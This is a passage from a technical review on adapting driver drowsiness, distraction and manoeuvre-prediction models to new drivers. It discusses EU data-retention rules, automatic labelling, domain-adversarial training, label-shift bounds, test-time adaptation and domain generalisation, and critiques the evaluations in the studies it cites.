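Drowsiness warnings have been compulsory in new cars in the European Union since July 2024, and distraction warnings since July 2026. Under Article 6(3) of *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), neither system may continuously record or retain data beyond what is necessary for the purposes of their collection or processing "within the closed-loop system". Third parties may not access the data at any time, and the systems must delete them immediately after processing.

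The regulation's definitions do not include "closed-loop system", and the article can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, the system must delete each clip of the driver's face as soon as it has assessed the clip, which leaves no footage to label. A more generous reading would count adapting to the driver as one of the purposes, so the system could keep whatever data the adaptation needs. Storing a few numbers, such as how far the driver's eyes are normally open, would probably be acceptable on either reading, because the drowsiness rules provide for calibration.

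Sending clips to an outside labelling company would break the rule on either reading, and the article makes no exception for drivers who consent. Federated learning, in which cars improve a shared model without sending out their recordings, would avoid breaking the ban on access, but the labels would still be missing. Carmakers can still pay volunteers for separate studies, since the article concerns the design of the warning systems.

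The same regulation requires every new car to have an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and the state of the safety systems around a collision. These recordings would be useful labels for the rarest events, but they can't help a personal model much, because the data must be anonymous and may be given to national authorities only for accident research and analysis.

These limits may spread. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), a United Nations forum on vehicle rules voted 35 to none in March 2026 to adopt a regulation on distraction warnings based on the European one.

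Article 6(3) covers only the two warnings, so it does not stop a cruise control from learning the gaps its driver keeps, or a navigation system from remembering a commute.

### Cars that label their own data

In manoeuvre prediction, the car can label the data itself. In *Personalized Maneuver Prediction at Intersections*, Losing, Hammer and Wersing (2017) used a smartphone and a GPS receiver to record 11 people on their daily commutes, which included 5,043 approaches to 285 intersections. The task was to predict, during the last four seconds of an approach, whether the driver would stop, turn or go straight on.

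Software did all the labelling. If the car slowed to 5 km/h or less within 20 metres of the intersection, it labelled the approach a stop. Otherwise it fitted one line to the GPS track before the intersection and another to the track after it, and labelled the approach a turn if the angle between them was more than 30 degrees. It labelled all other approaches as going straight. The method makes some mistakes, mostly confusing turns with going straight at oddly shaped intersections.

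The models used the car's speed, acceleration and distance from the intersection, along with a quantity that combines all three:

v² + 2da

Here v is the speed, d the distance and a the acceleration, which is negative when the car is braking. The result is the square of the speed the car would have at the intersection if it kept braking or accelerating at the same rate. A car 40 metres away, travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 2 m/s², would arrive at about 21 km/h, which suggests a turn. If it were braking at 2.4 m/s², it would arrive almost at a standstill, which suggests a stop.

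The researchers compared average models with personal models. They trained the average models on ten drivers and tested them on the eleventh (leave-one-driver-out). Each personal model started with no data and learned from only one driver. For each approach, it predicted the outcome, received the automatic label and then updated itself.

The personal models were more accurate than the average models from the second approach to the same intersection, after just one commute. Turns were the hardest to predict. The average model recognised 36% of the data points from turns, a personal model of the same type recognised 46%, and a personal model that also received the intersection's coordinates recognised 67%.

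The researchers then checked whether the personal models had learned the driver or the route. The average model had an error rate of 29%. The personal models had an error rate of 24% when the researchers held out one approach at a time, so that a model had usually seen other approaches to the same intersection, and 30% when they held out every approach to an intersection. They conclude that the advantage comes mainly from intersections the driver has already used. They could not confirm that drivers have a personal way of approaching intersections in general.

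Knowing the driver may still help a little at unfamiliar intersections. The personal models nearly tied with the average model there, although each had learned from a mean of about 460 approaches, compared with about 4,600 for the average model. A fairer test would start from the average model and then add the driver's own data. So far, the result is promising for commuters but of little use to someone driving a hire car through an unfamiliar town.

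Following distance is better suited to learning from the individual driver. In *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022) inferred each driver's apparent aims when following another car from recordings of everyday driving, then grouped similar drivers. They could predict a driver's style with 85.7% accuracy from fewer than ten episodes of car following, and they designed a cruise control around the result. A driver could produce that many episodes on one motorway trip, and nobody would need to label them.

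### How far automatic labels reach

Most later work on automatic labelling aims to save developers effort on large datasets, not to adapt a car to its owner. *MEAT* (2022) extracts manoeuvres from recorded trajectories using a detailed map, and notes that Honda's public driving dataset and several others depend on manual labels. *Learning and Predicting Multimodal Vehicle Action Distributions in a Unified Probabilistic Model* (Richter, Barragán and Karaman, 2022) presents a model that groups vehicle movements without any labels. The groups closely resembled familiar categories such as going straight or turning left.

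People still take part in labelling. For *Strategic Fusion of Vision Language Models* (2025), a model that interprets images and text annotated driving videos, and the researchers then inspected its output by hand. *DriveAgent-R1* (2025) describes using fixed rules to turn vehicle trajectories into labelled actions. A similar model and human checkers help to tune the thresholds in those rules, and complicated cases receive further refinement.

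All of these methods label what the vehicle did, which is not always what the driver intended. If a driver checks the mirror, starts to move over, notices a car alongside and gives up, the automatic label is "straight on", although a warning system should have recognised the intended lane change. Assistance systems can also distort their own labels, because a lane-keeping system that steers the car back prevents the event it was meant to predict. A model retrained on such records could gradually stop detecting the situations in which the driver needed it.

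Uchiyama and colleagues suggest that artificial intelligence could learn to imitate their raters, which would make drowsiness labels easy to obtain. But that labelling model would also have learned from other people's faces, all of them in their twenties in this study, so it would probably misjudge the same unusual drivers as the model it was meant to correct. For drowsiness and distraction, a car therefore mostly has to rely on unlabelled driving data from the new driver.

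| Task | Source of the label | Free, late or by human effort? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning or stopping at an intersection | The car's track and speed | Free, within seconds | Mostly improves predictions at familiar intersections |
| Changing lanes | The car crossing the lane marking | Free, within seconds | An abandoned lane change counts as driving straight on |
| Following distance | The gaps the driver keeps | Free, after a few episodes | Ordinary gaps say little about emergency braking |
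| Stopping or going at a yellow light | What the driver did | Free but late, since each light gives one example | Close decisions are uncommon |
| Emergency braking | The car's own braking record | Free but very late, perhaps after years | Too few examples from any one driver |
| Driving style | Ratings by the driver and a passenger, or automatic grouping | Human effort for ratings; free but late for groups | Ratings are opinions, and groups depend on the other drivers in the data |
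| Visual distraction | People marking gaze on video, or the driver looking at set points | Human effort | European rules restrict who may see the video |
| Cognitive distraction | The driver's own account, or a set mental task | Human effort | Video does not show it reliably |
| Drowsiness | The driver's ratings or trained observers | Human effort | Ratings vary between people, and provoking drowsiness on the road is dangerous |

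## Can unlabelled driving from the new person repair the model?

Unlabelled driving from the new person can recover part of the lost accuracy. In the best result on new drivers described below, it recovered more than half. But some methods gained almost nothing, and several did worse than the unadapted model. Much depends on whether the new driver's recordings contain about the same mixture of outcomes as the training data.

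### Domain-adversarial training, step by step

Tonutti and colleagues applied domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and colleagues published in 2016, to manoeuvre anticipation. The method trains a network to do its task while making its internal features useless for telling apart two domains, here the training drivers and the new driver. In terms of the Ben-David bound, it is meant to reduce both the error on the training drivers and the distance between them and the new driver.

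The network has three parts:

- The feature extractor turns each clip into a list of numbers, called features. It is the recurrent network described earlier, without its last layer.
- The task classifier uses the features to give a probability for each of the five outcomes.
- The domain classifier uses the same features to estimate whether the clip shows a training driver or the new one.

Each training step works like this:

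1. The computer draws a batch of 128 clips, half of them labelled clips of the training drivers and half unlabelled clips of the new driver. The new driver has fewer clips, so each one comes up several times in a pass through the data.
2. The feature extractor processes all 128 clips, and both classifiers make their predictions.
3. The task loss measures how wrong the manoeuvre predictions are. A mask gives the new driver's clips a weight of zero here, so their labels have no influence and need not exist.
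4. The domain loss measures how wrong the domain classifier is on all 128 clips.
5. The training procedure adjusts the task classifier to reduce the task loss and the domain classifier to reduce the domain loss. It adjusts the feature extractor to reduce the task loss and increase the domain loss.

The push in the opposite direction comes from a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. A gradient shows how much the loss would change with each of the network's weights. The layer passes the features forward unchanged, but it multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The feature extractor therefore minimises:

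L = L_task − λ × L_domain

λ is a setting that the researchers choose, and it is unrelated to the λ in the Ben-David bound.

Suppose raising one weight in the feature extractor a little would lower the task loss by 3 units and the domain loss by 5. With λ at 0.1, L changes by −3 + 0.5 = −2.5, so training raises the weight. With λ at 1.1, L changes by −3 + 5.5 = +2.5, so training lowers the weight. Lowering it reduces accuracy somewhat on the training drivers but makes the new driver harder to tell apart from them.

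In the earlier example of the head-angle detector, the raw angle identifies a driver who turns the head less than others. The angle measured from the driver's own average still shows a mirror check without identifying the driver. Adversarial training should push the network towards features like this one without anyone having to think of them.

If λ is too small, the features work well for the training drivers but poorly for others, as in ordinary training. If it is too large, the features become the same for everybody but no longer distinguish between manoeuvres. In the extreme case, the extractor could output the same numbers for every clip, leaving both the domain classifier and the task classifier to guess.

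### Six new drivers and a simulator

Tonutti and colleagues tested the method on Brain4Cars by holding out one driver at a time. They trained the network on labelled clips from all the other drivers and some unlabelled clips from the held-out driver, then tested it on that driver's remaining clips. They also tried pre-training the feature extractor on the labelled drivers before starting the adversarial training. The results for new drivers are averages over six people.

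| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain4Cars, drivers mixed | 92.3 | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| Brain4Cars, new driver, no adaptation | 60.9 | 57.7 | 58.0 |
| Brain4Cars, new driver, adversarial training | 71.7 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| Brain4Cars, new driver, pre-training and adversarial training | 77.7 | 75.6 | 76.8 |
| Simulator, no adaptation | 27.3 | 31.5 | 29.0 |
| Simulator, adversarial training | 47.5 | 38.7 | 42.6 |
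| Simulator, pre-training and adversarial training | 72.6 | 55.1 | 62.7 |

Holding the driver out of training lowered F1 by 33.3 points, and the full method recovered 18.8 of them. The warnings came no later, at about 3.8 seconds before the manoeuvre. The adapted network still missed about one manoeuvre in four.

For the simulator test, five people each spent 30 to 50 minutes playing a truck-driving game modified so that they drove a car. A webcam on the middle of three screens filmed their faces. The researchers cut the recordings into 113 clips and used all five people as the new domain, so the test changed the drivers, the camera and the position of the mirrors at once. Adaptation more than doubled the F1, but a network pre-trained on Brain4Cars and then trained on labelled clips from the same five people reached 90.8.

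These are large gains, and the researchers tested the model on clips they had not used for adaptation. But six drivers is a very small sample, and the researchers report only the average, so the model may have done worse on one or two drivers after adaptation.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the domain classifier, because the best network had two rounds of training and the unadapted one had only one. The missing comparison is a network trained for both rounds with λ set to zero in the second.

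The researchers used a λ of 1.10 and report that values near 1 worked best. They do not describe using a separate set of drivers to choose it. If they chose λ by comparing scores on the test clips, the published scores are somewhat too high. A carmaker could not choose it that way for a new customer, because there would be no labels for computing a score. The best value in one study is also not much help in another. Ma, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Depersonalized Cross-Subject Vigilance Estimation with Adversarial Domain Generalization*, searched for λ only between 0.00001 and 0.1.

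Ma and colleagues used adversarial training to estimate how far drivers' eyes were closed from their brain waves and eye movements. They used the 23 recordings in SEED-VIG, the simulator collection described earlier. With the new driver's unlabelled data, the correlation between the estimates and the measured eye closure averaged 0.840, compared with 0.761 for a model without adaptation. The model without adaptation was linear, so part of the gain may come from using a neural network. Related networks that had no data from the new driver did about as well, with correlations of 0.832 and 0.844.

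The method also needs the new driver's clips in advance, so the driver would make at least the first trip with the unadapted model. It needs the training drivers' labelled clips too, because they fill half of every batch. So either the car stores those clips or the new driver's recordings leave the car.

The clips in this study could also have been labelled automatically, because each one ends just as the manoeuvre begins. A car that can cut its recordings at that moment can also record which manoeuvre followed, so it could retrain on labelled clips, as in the commuting study by Losing, Hammer and Wersing. Tonutti and colleagues did not compare their method with retraining on labelled clips. Their result is therefore more interesting as a sign of what might work for drowsiness and distraction, where the car has no such labels.

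### A motorway commuter and a city driver

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved that any method that makes the features of two groups of drivers match must produce errors when the outcomes occur in different proportions in the two groups.

In an example with invented proportions, a model only has to tell turns from lane changes. The training drivers drive in a city, and 80% of their manoeuvres are turns. The new driver commutes by motorway, and only 10% are turns. If the adversarial training succeeds completely, the commuter's features have exactly the same distribution as the city drivers'. The task classifier receives only these features, so it has to predict "turn" equally often for the commuter and the city drivers.

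If the model is always right about the city drivers, it predicts a turn for 80% of the commuter's manoeuvres. Only 10% are turns, so at least 70% of its predictions for the commuter are wrong. If it predicted turns 10% of the time, it could be right about the commuter, but at least 70% of its predictions for the city drivers would be wrong. At any rate in between, the two error rates still add up to at least 70 percentage points.

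Zhao and colleagues give a more general formula for yes-or-no questions:

error on the training drivers + error on the new driver ≥ ½ × (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y measures how much the proportions of outcomes differ and d_Z how much the features differ. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The formula applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z.

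For the commuter and the city drivers, d_Y is 0.63. If the features match exactly, d_Z is 0 and the two errors must add up to at least 20 points. This limit is weaker than the 70 points from counting, and the researchers say their bound is not the tightest possible. The formula also covers partial matching. The minimum falls to about 5 points if d_Z is 0.3, and to zero if d_Z is 0.63. A model for the commuter should therefore keep some of the difference between the drivers, which adversarial training tries to remove.

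The problem is worse for drowsiness. Researchers often train on equal numbers of drowsy and alert windows, but a new driver may be drowsy in 2% of windows or none. Even a network that classified the training drivers perfectly, and exactly matched the new driver's feature distribution to theirs, would flag half of the new driver's windows as drowsy. At least 48% of the new driver's windows would then be false alarms. The first recordings a car collects are likely to contain this little drowsiness.

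Matching the two sets of readings can fail even when the event is equally common in both. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, the training readings lie between −1 and 0, and the event occurs in the upper half of that range. The new readings lie between 1 and 2, and the event occurs in the lower half. The rule "event between −0.5 and 1.5" is right for both. Adding 1 to the training readings and subtracting 1 from the new ones makes them match perfectly between 0 and 1, but the event is still in the upper half for one group and the lower half for the other. Any rule that is right for a reading in one group is now wrong for the same reading in the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%. A domain classifier would not detect this problem, because it could no longer tell the two groups apart.

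Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three collections of digit images, each with different proportions of the digits. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the new collection rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the training collection kept rising. Stopping at the peak would require labels from the new collection.

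The gains on Brain4Cars and the simulator are consistent with the theorem. By clip count, the proportions of the five outcomes in the two collections differ by only about 13 points in total, compared with 70 for the commuter. Driving straight on, for example, makes up 39% of the Brain4Cars clips and 28% of the simulator clips. In this respect, the simulator test was fairly easy for adversarial training, and a test on a real commuter would be harder.

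### Correcting for the mixture of outcomes

One reply to the objection is to reweight the training data. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) accepts that plain matching is "fundamentally flawed" when the proportions differ. If turns make up 10% of the commuter's manoeuvres and 80% of the city drivers', each turn in the training data can be weighted by an eighth and each lane change by four and a half. The weighted training data then have the commuter's proportions, and matching the features no longer forces those errors.

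For manoeuvres this is easy, because the car can count its own turns and lane changes. For drowsiness, someone has to estimate the proportions from the model's own output. The network by Zhou, Cheng and Zhang caught about 85% of fatigued windows in new drivers and wrongly flagged about 14% of alert ones. If it flags 20% of another driver's windows and q is that driver's true share of fatigued windows, then:

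0.85q + 0.14(1 − q) = 0.20

This gives a q of about 8%. But the calculation assumes that the network makes the same kinds of errors on this driver as on others. That is often untrue, which is why the model needs adapting. Suppose the driver is never fatigued but has unusual brain waves, so the network flags 25% of their windows as fatigued. The calculation would then estimate that they are fatigued 15% of the time, and the adaptation would try to match some of their alert windows with other people's fatigued ones.

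Another approach is to match the features separately for each outcome, so that lane changes line up with lane changes and turns with turns. The condition to meet, called generalised label shift in the 2020 paper, is that the features of a given outcome have the same distribution for everyone, though the outcomes can occur in any proportion. This would rule out the example with the flipped halves. But the new driver's clips have no labels, so the model has to sort them by its own predictions.

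*Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) explains why neither step fully removes the tension. Making the features more alike reduces the distance in the Ben-David bound but can increase the error of the best joint rule, and nobody can measure that error without labels from the new driver.

### Self-training with a new camera

In self-training, a model labels new data with its own predictions and then trains on those labels, called pseudo-labels. This works if most of the predictions are right. If the model mistakes a driver's narrow eyes for closed ones, self-training reinforces the mistake.

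In *Cross-View Cross-Modal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Driver Monitoring System*, Bhalla, Hellert and Kasneci (2025) used pseudo-labels to adapt a model to a different type of camera. Their data came from Drive&Act, more than 12 hours of video of people doing distracting things in a car cabin, filmed from five positions. They first trained a video network on labelled infrared clips from three positions, with an extra loss that pulls together the features of the same activity seen from different angles. They then gave it unlabelled colour clips from one of these positions.

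For each colour clip, the method uses pseudo-labels to find infrared clips that probably show the same activity, and trains the network to give the matched clips similar features. The lower layers of the network stay fixed, which leaves enough memory for batches of 64 clips from each camera type.

| Test of the better of two networks | Training on one infrared camera only | Full method |
|---|---|---|
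| Infrared, same position | 89.0% | 89.4% |
| Colour, same position | 42.0% | 89.3% |
| Infrared, a position left out of training | 21.7% | 38.9% |
| Infrared, another dataset | 9.9% | 24.9% |

Adaptation recovered all the accuracy lost on the colour camera. Pseudo-labels and unlabelled colour clips brought it to 88.7% even without training on several camera positions. The gain at the unfamiliar camera position came almost entirely from labelled clips at other positions, which gave 38.6% accuracy without any adaptation. The model had no unlabelled data from that position or from the other dataset, and it was still wrong most of the time on both.

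The colour test was about as favourable as such a test can be. The cameras in Drive&Act were synchronised, so the infrared and colour clips presumably show the same sessions, with the same activities in the same proportions, which avoids the problem of the commuter. Bhalla and colleagues divided the data 70-15-15 into training, validation and test sets and do not mention keeping each person's clips in a single set, so the 89.3% may well be a score on familiar drivers. The result is good evidence that unlabelled video can help a model move from one type of sensor to another, but only weak evidence that it can help with a new person.

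### Adapting during the drive

Test-time adaptation updates a model with each new reading while the model is in use. The car needs only the trained network, not the training drivers' recordings, and adaptation can begin on the first trip.

Jang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation*, tried this with brain-wave recordings. They trained a small network on the lane-drift recordings described earlier, holding out each of the 11 people in turn. The network received the held-out person's three-second segments one at a time and in order, as it would in a car.

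Without adaptation, the network's F1 averaged 67.2. Six of the seven existing adaptation methods they tried made it worse.

| Method | What it uses to normalise the new driver's data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Average and spread from the training drivers | 67.2 |
| Tent | Average and spread of the current segment | 6.5 |
| CoTTA | Average and spread of the current segment | 10.5 |
| Wimpff and colleagues' method | Average and spread of the current segment | 42.0 |
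| NOTE | Running average and spread from the new driver | 36.1 |
| RoTTA | Running average and spread from the new driver | 52.2 |
| SAR | A layer meant to be less sensitive to single segments | 55.1 |
| T3A | No change to the network, only to its final classifier | 70.0 |
| Jang and colleagues' method | Average and spread from the training drivers | 81.7 |

The failures come from batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales each feature z inside the network:

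output = γ × (z − average) / spread + β

The average and spread normally come from the training data, while γ and β are weights that the network learns. Many adaptation methods replace the average and spread with the new driver's, much like measuring head angles from the driver's own average. But if the average comes from one three-second segment, subtracting it can remove the level that distinguishes drowsy from alert. A running average has the same problem, but it develops more slowly, through label shift within a single drive. When a driver has been drowsy for ten minutes, the average moves towards drowsiness, and drowsy readings start to look normal.

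Jang and colleagues therefore kept the training drivers' average and spread and changed only γ and β. Their method has three main steps:

- It adjusts γ and β so that the network's predictions become more decisive, a technique called entropy minimisation.
- It keeps a memory of 16 recent segments, dropping those that are old or that the network finds hard to classify.
- It averages the features of the segments in memory that the network labels drowsy, does the same for alert, and assigns each new segment to whichever average it resembles more. This step is a form of self-training.

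The researchers' method had an F1 of 40.7 with a running average, but zero when it took the average and spread from the new driver's own segment. Fixing the average and spread also lifted Tent and CoTTA above the unadapted network. Much of the poor record of test-time adaptation here therefore comes from how the average and spread are set.

The adapted network caught 91% of the drowsy segments, up from 67%, and a larger share of its alarms were correct. Scores rose for nine of the 11 drivers, in one case from 62.0 to 95.6, and fell for the other two, from 69.0 to 64.5 and from 29.5 to 28.3. Adaptation did not help this last driver, who needed it most, perhaps because the method relies on the network's own first predictions and most of those were wrong.

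The test data also favoured the method. Besides keeping only people who became clearly tired, the researchers chose each person's most balanced session and left out segments between alert and drowsy. The test therefore included no one who stayed alert throughout, as most drivers do on most trips. For such a driver, every segment the network labelled drowsy would be a mistake, and the method would average those segments and look for more like them. The researchers say they chose a memory size of 16 because it worked best in preliminary experiments, but they do not say whether those experiments involved the same drivers.

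A result with labels on the same collection gives some idea of how much further accuracy could improve. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MSANet*, trained a different network on the other drivers, then fine-tuned it on labelled data from half of each new driver's segments. Its F1 on the other half was 83.7, only two points above the result with no labels. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and Gu and colleagues do not mention separating the two halves in time. They call their test "cross-subject transfer", which many readers would take to mean that the new driver supplied no labels.

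### Subtracting the first minute

The largest of these tests on new drivers was less encouraging for matching. Gao and Lv (2026), in *Cross-subject EEG driving fatigue detection*, compared 15 existing models on brain-wave recordings from 50 people, holding out one person at a time. The best unadapted model had a macro-F1 of 0.587, and a method that matches the training drivers' features to those of the new driver's unlabelled data reached 0.597. On SEED-VIG, where the models estimated eye closure on a scale from 0 to 1, the same matching method had a typical error of 0.273, worse than the best unadapted model's 0.225.

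Zhao and colleagues' theorem shows that matching whole distributions can fail when the datasets contain different proportions of each class. People who tire at different speeds will have different proportions of fatigue in their recordings. That may explain the poor result, although Gao and Lv did not test it.

Their own method uses much less of the new driver's data. It averages the driver's brain-wave readings over the first 60 seconds and subtracts this average from every later reading. The readings are differential entropies, which depend on the variance σ² of the signal in each frequency band:

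h = ½ log(2πeσ²)

If σ₀² is the typical variance in the first minute, subtracting gives:

h − h₀ = ½ log(σ² / σ₀²)

The result depends only on how much stronger or weaker the rhythm has become since the start of the drive. If one person's signal is half as strong as another's, perhaps because of a thicker skull, both variances shrink by the same factor and that difference disappears from the result.

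The same network's macro-F1 on the 50 drivers was 0.655 with this step and 0.583 without it, and the lower score was no better than those of the existing models. On SEED-VIG, the error was 0.209 with the step and 0.255 without. The comparison with the existing models is less fair, because they used only the current reading, while the new network also used the preceding minutes.

The length of the opening period hardly mattered. One second gave 0.656 and two minutes gave 0.654, possibly because the researchers had already smoothed the readings over time. The driver did not have to be fully alert at the start either, because the step removes a constant offset. Going by the sleep-deprivation results of Chua, Yeo and colleagues, this step should suit brain waves but not PERCLOS.

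A macro-F1 of 0.655 is still low, and harder tasks remain unsolved. *Bidirectional Temporal Dynamics Modeling for EEG-based Driving Fatigue Recognition* (2026) reports a marked drop in performance on new people when a network had to distinguish three levels of fatigue on SEED-VIG, and lists unsupervised domain adaptation as future work. Gao and Lv point out that a loose electrode in the opening minute would distort the reference, which their method never updates during the drive.

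Subtraction also fits the European limits on stored data better, because the car needs to keep only a few numbers about the driver, whereas adversarial training needs the recordings.

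## Can a model be trained to work on drivers it has no data from?

A hire car has no recordings of a new driver to adapt to, so its model has to rely on what it learned from other people. Domain generalisation methods train a model to favour whatever carries over between drivers, cars or datasets. In the driver studies described below, these methods scored from five points worse to eight points better than ordinary training, and the best result has serious problems. Starting from a model pretrained on millions of general images has sometimes helped more, mainly where there were few drivers to learn from.

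### How the methods work

Some methods are designed to remove the driver's identity from the model's features. They use the adversarial training described earlier, with its gradient reversal layer, but the domain classifier is trained to identify which training driver a clip comes from. Training uses no clips from the new driver. If the features no longer show which of 20 drivers produced them, a 21st driver's features may also resemble those the model was trained on, although training doesn't test this. If one training driver was drowsy far more often than the rest, removing that driver's identity also removes some information about drowsiness.

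Other methods penalise rules that hold for only some drivers. VREx, or variance risk extrapolation, minimises:

L = average error + β × variance of the errors between drivers

Suppose a rule based on head angle is wrong 5% of the time for two training drivers and 26% of the time for a third, who moves their eyes instead of their head. A rule based on the eyes is wrong 14% of the time for all three. Ordinary training selects the head rule because its average error is lower, at 12%. VREx adds β times the variance of the error rates across drivers to the average error. That variance is 0.0098 for the head rule and zero for the eye rule, so VREx selects the eye rule once β is above about 2. GroupDRO also selects the eye rule, because it minimises the error of the group with the highest error. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same final rule is best in every domain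 (here, for every driver).

The penalty can lower overall accuracy. If one new driver in three is like the third training driver, the head rule still makes fewer mistakes overall than the eye rule. The eye rule is the better choice only if such drivers are more common on the road than in the training data, or if accuracy for the worst-served driver matters more than average accuracy.

Meta-learning practises on simulated newcomers. At each step, the computer sets aside some of the training drivers, works out how it would adjust the model to suit the others, and checks how the adjusted model does on those it set aside. It then changes the original model to reduce:

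L = F(θ) + β × G(θ − α∇F(θ))

Here θ stands for the model's weights, F is the loss on the remaining drivers, G is the loss on the simulated newcomers, and α is the size of the trial adjustment. When α is small, the second part is roughly G(θ) − α∇F(θ)·∇G(θ). The dot product is large when both groups' data push the weights in the same direction, so training favours changes that reduce both losses. None of the driver studies below tests this method.

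Data augmentation can simulate drivers who were never recorded. MixStyle takes the features of two clips and gives one of them an average and spread somewhere between the two, keeping its label. Suppose one person's glances have an average head angle of 30 degrees and another's average 10. A mirror check 10 degrees beyond the first person's average is at 40 degrees, and the blended copy is at 30, as if someone with an average of 20 degrees had made it. Blending can only simulate drivers who fall between the recorded ones. Banerjee and colleagues recorded some of this variety directly. In one of their datasets, people in a parked car looked at each region in three ways: mainly by turning their heads (like owls), mainly by moving their eyes (like lizards), and naturally.

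The simplest approach is to choose inputs that vary little between people. For instance, if a thick skull weakens two brain-wave bands equally, the ratio between them stays the same. In *Cross-Driver Domain Generalization for Improved Drowsiness Recognition Based on EEG Signals*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the three slower bands (delta, theta and alpha) worked much better on new drivers than the two faster ones, and that signals from the front of the head worked better than those from other regions.

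### Drowsiness and workload in new drivers

Li and colleagues combined several of these methods. Two mappers bring different people's brain-wave features closer together, another step mixes the results, and adversarial training then hides the remaining information that identifies the person. In a leave-one-driver-out test, accuracy averaged 81.3%, compared with 79.4% for the best earlier model. Because the earlier model was a different system, it is unclear how much of the two-point gain came from the generalisation methods.

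Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a more useful comparison in *DrowsyDG-Phys*. Their model detects drowsiness from heart signals, skin conductance and breathing, and they used four datasets with a total of 192 people. They recruited 60 of these people themselves, and each rode for 90 minutes in a simulated self-driving car at one of six combinations of cabin temperature and carbon dioxide level. In the other datasets, the drowsiness came from lost sleep, mental tasks or a monotonous drive. The labels came from participants' own ratings in three datasets and from outside raters in the fourth.

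The researchers added three things to ordinary training:

- a loss function that ignores training examples whose labels look doubtful, because self-ratings are unreliable;
- a term that pulls together windows with the same label, whichever dataset they come from, and pushes the drowsy and alert averages apart;
- a term that gives a window and copies of it, shifted by up to a second, similar features.

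In the main test, the researchers trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth, so the people, the sensors, the cause of drowsiness and the labelling could all be new at once. They report an average accuracy of 78.5%, although the four results in their table average 78.9%. In a second test, they trained on 60% of the people in a dataset, tested on the rest and got 88.4%. This is weak evidence for domain generalisation, because the best plain network scored 87.1% and they tried no other generalisation methods in this test.

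In the main test, they ran four standard methods on their own network. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

| Training method, on the same network | Accuracy | Change from ordinary training, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the pooled data | 71.3% | – |
| MixStyle | 66.5% | −4.8 |
| Adversarial training | 69.0% | −2.2 |
| GroupDRO | 71.7% | +0.4 |
| VREx | 76.0% | +4.7 |
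| Only the loss that ignores doubtful labels | 76.0% | +4.7 |
| DrowsyDG-Phys, all three additions | 78.9% | +7.6 |

MixStyle, adversarial training and GroupDRO all did worse than a different network with ordinary training, which averaged 73.5%. The researchers suggest that adversarial training is unstable and that MixStyle suits another type of network. The loss for doubtful labels alone gave most of the gain from DrowsyDG-Phys. This loss corrects for people's unreliable ratings more than for differences in their bodies.

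These scores are probably too high, because the researchers stopped training when accuracy on the test dataset was highest, which nobody could do for a real new driver. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. On one dataset, the model's accuracy is 76.3%, but it correctly identified only 62.4% of the drowsy windows and 73.7% of the alert ones. Accuracy is a weighted average of those two shares, so it can't be higher than both. Two of the four results behind the 88.4% have the same problem. Either the tables contain errors or the researchers averaged the measures in a way they don't describe.

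*Multi-Source Domain Generalization for ECG-Based Cognitive Load Estimation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used heart signals to estimate mental workload. The researchers trained on two datasets and tested on a third, in all three combinations. Two of the datasets came from driving. Adversarial training alone raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2 points. Adding random variation to the features, in proportion to their normal spread, raised it by 2.2 to 4.1 points. Using both raised it by 3.1 to 4.8 points, to between 61% and 74% at telling low workload from high.

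### When an algorithm decides who counts as a driver

In *C-DIRA*, Inoshita (2025) built a small network that recognises distracted behaviour in the State Farm images and used adversarial training to hide differences in appearance. This training needs a domain label for every image. Inoshita used a clustering algorithm to assign the labels, sorting the images into 30 groups by their features in a network pretrained on general photographs.

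To test the model on unfamiliar domains, Inoshita left one cluster out of training at a time. The model did about as well as MobileNetV3, a standard small network, on the larger clusters and considerably better on the small ones. But one person's images can fall into several clusters, perhaps because the light changed or the person turned round, so leaving out one cluster can still leave that person in the training data. Some clusters may also group images by behaviour, and leaving those out would remove examples of the behaviour the model must learn to recognise. Inoshita acknowledges that the clusters may not match the true domains. The test therefore shows some robustness to unusual images, but it is not strictly a test on unseen drivers.

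The main accuracy figures come from a random split, in which the same drivers can appear in both the training and test sets. C-DIRA scored 99.2% and MobileNetV3 scored 99.5%, a difference of about seven images. Adversarial training raised C-DIRA's score from 98.7% to 99.2%, but a gain on familiar drivers doesn't show whether it would also help with new ones.

The dataset does include driver identities, although Inoshita used clusters in the belief that it didn't. Hasan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models can Identify Distracted Driver Behavior from Naturalistic Videos*, used those identities to test models on drivers left out of training. In their test, an older version of MobileNet scored 80%.

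### Comparison with ordinary training on everyone

Ordinary training pools the data from all the drivers and minimises the average error. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2020 that, with careful tuning and the same test procedure, it did about as well as the special methods, though they used general benchmarks, not driver data. The revised version of *REVELIO* (Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues, 2025) summarises this result and a 2026 benchmark by Dong and colleagues, which found only marginal gains for methods that combine several kinds of input. Those methods have mostly been tested on recognising actions.

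Pooling is hard to beat because a driver held out from a dataset usually came through the same recruitment, sat in the same car and had their data labelled in the same way as everyone else. The average error over the training drivers is therefore a reasonable estimate of the error for the new one, and ordinary training minimises that average directly. The special methods have more to correct when the new domain differs systematically from the old ones.

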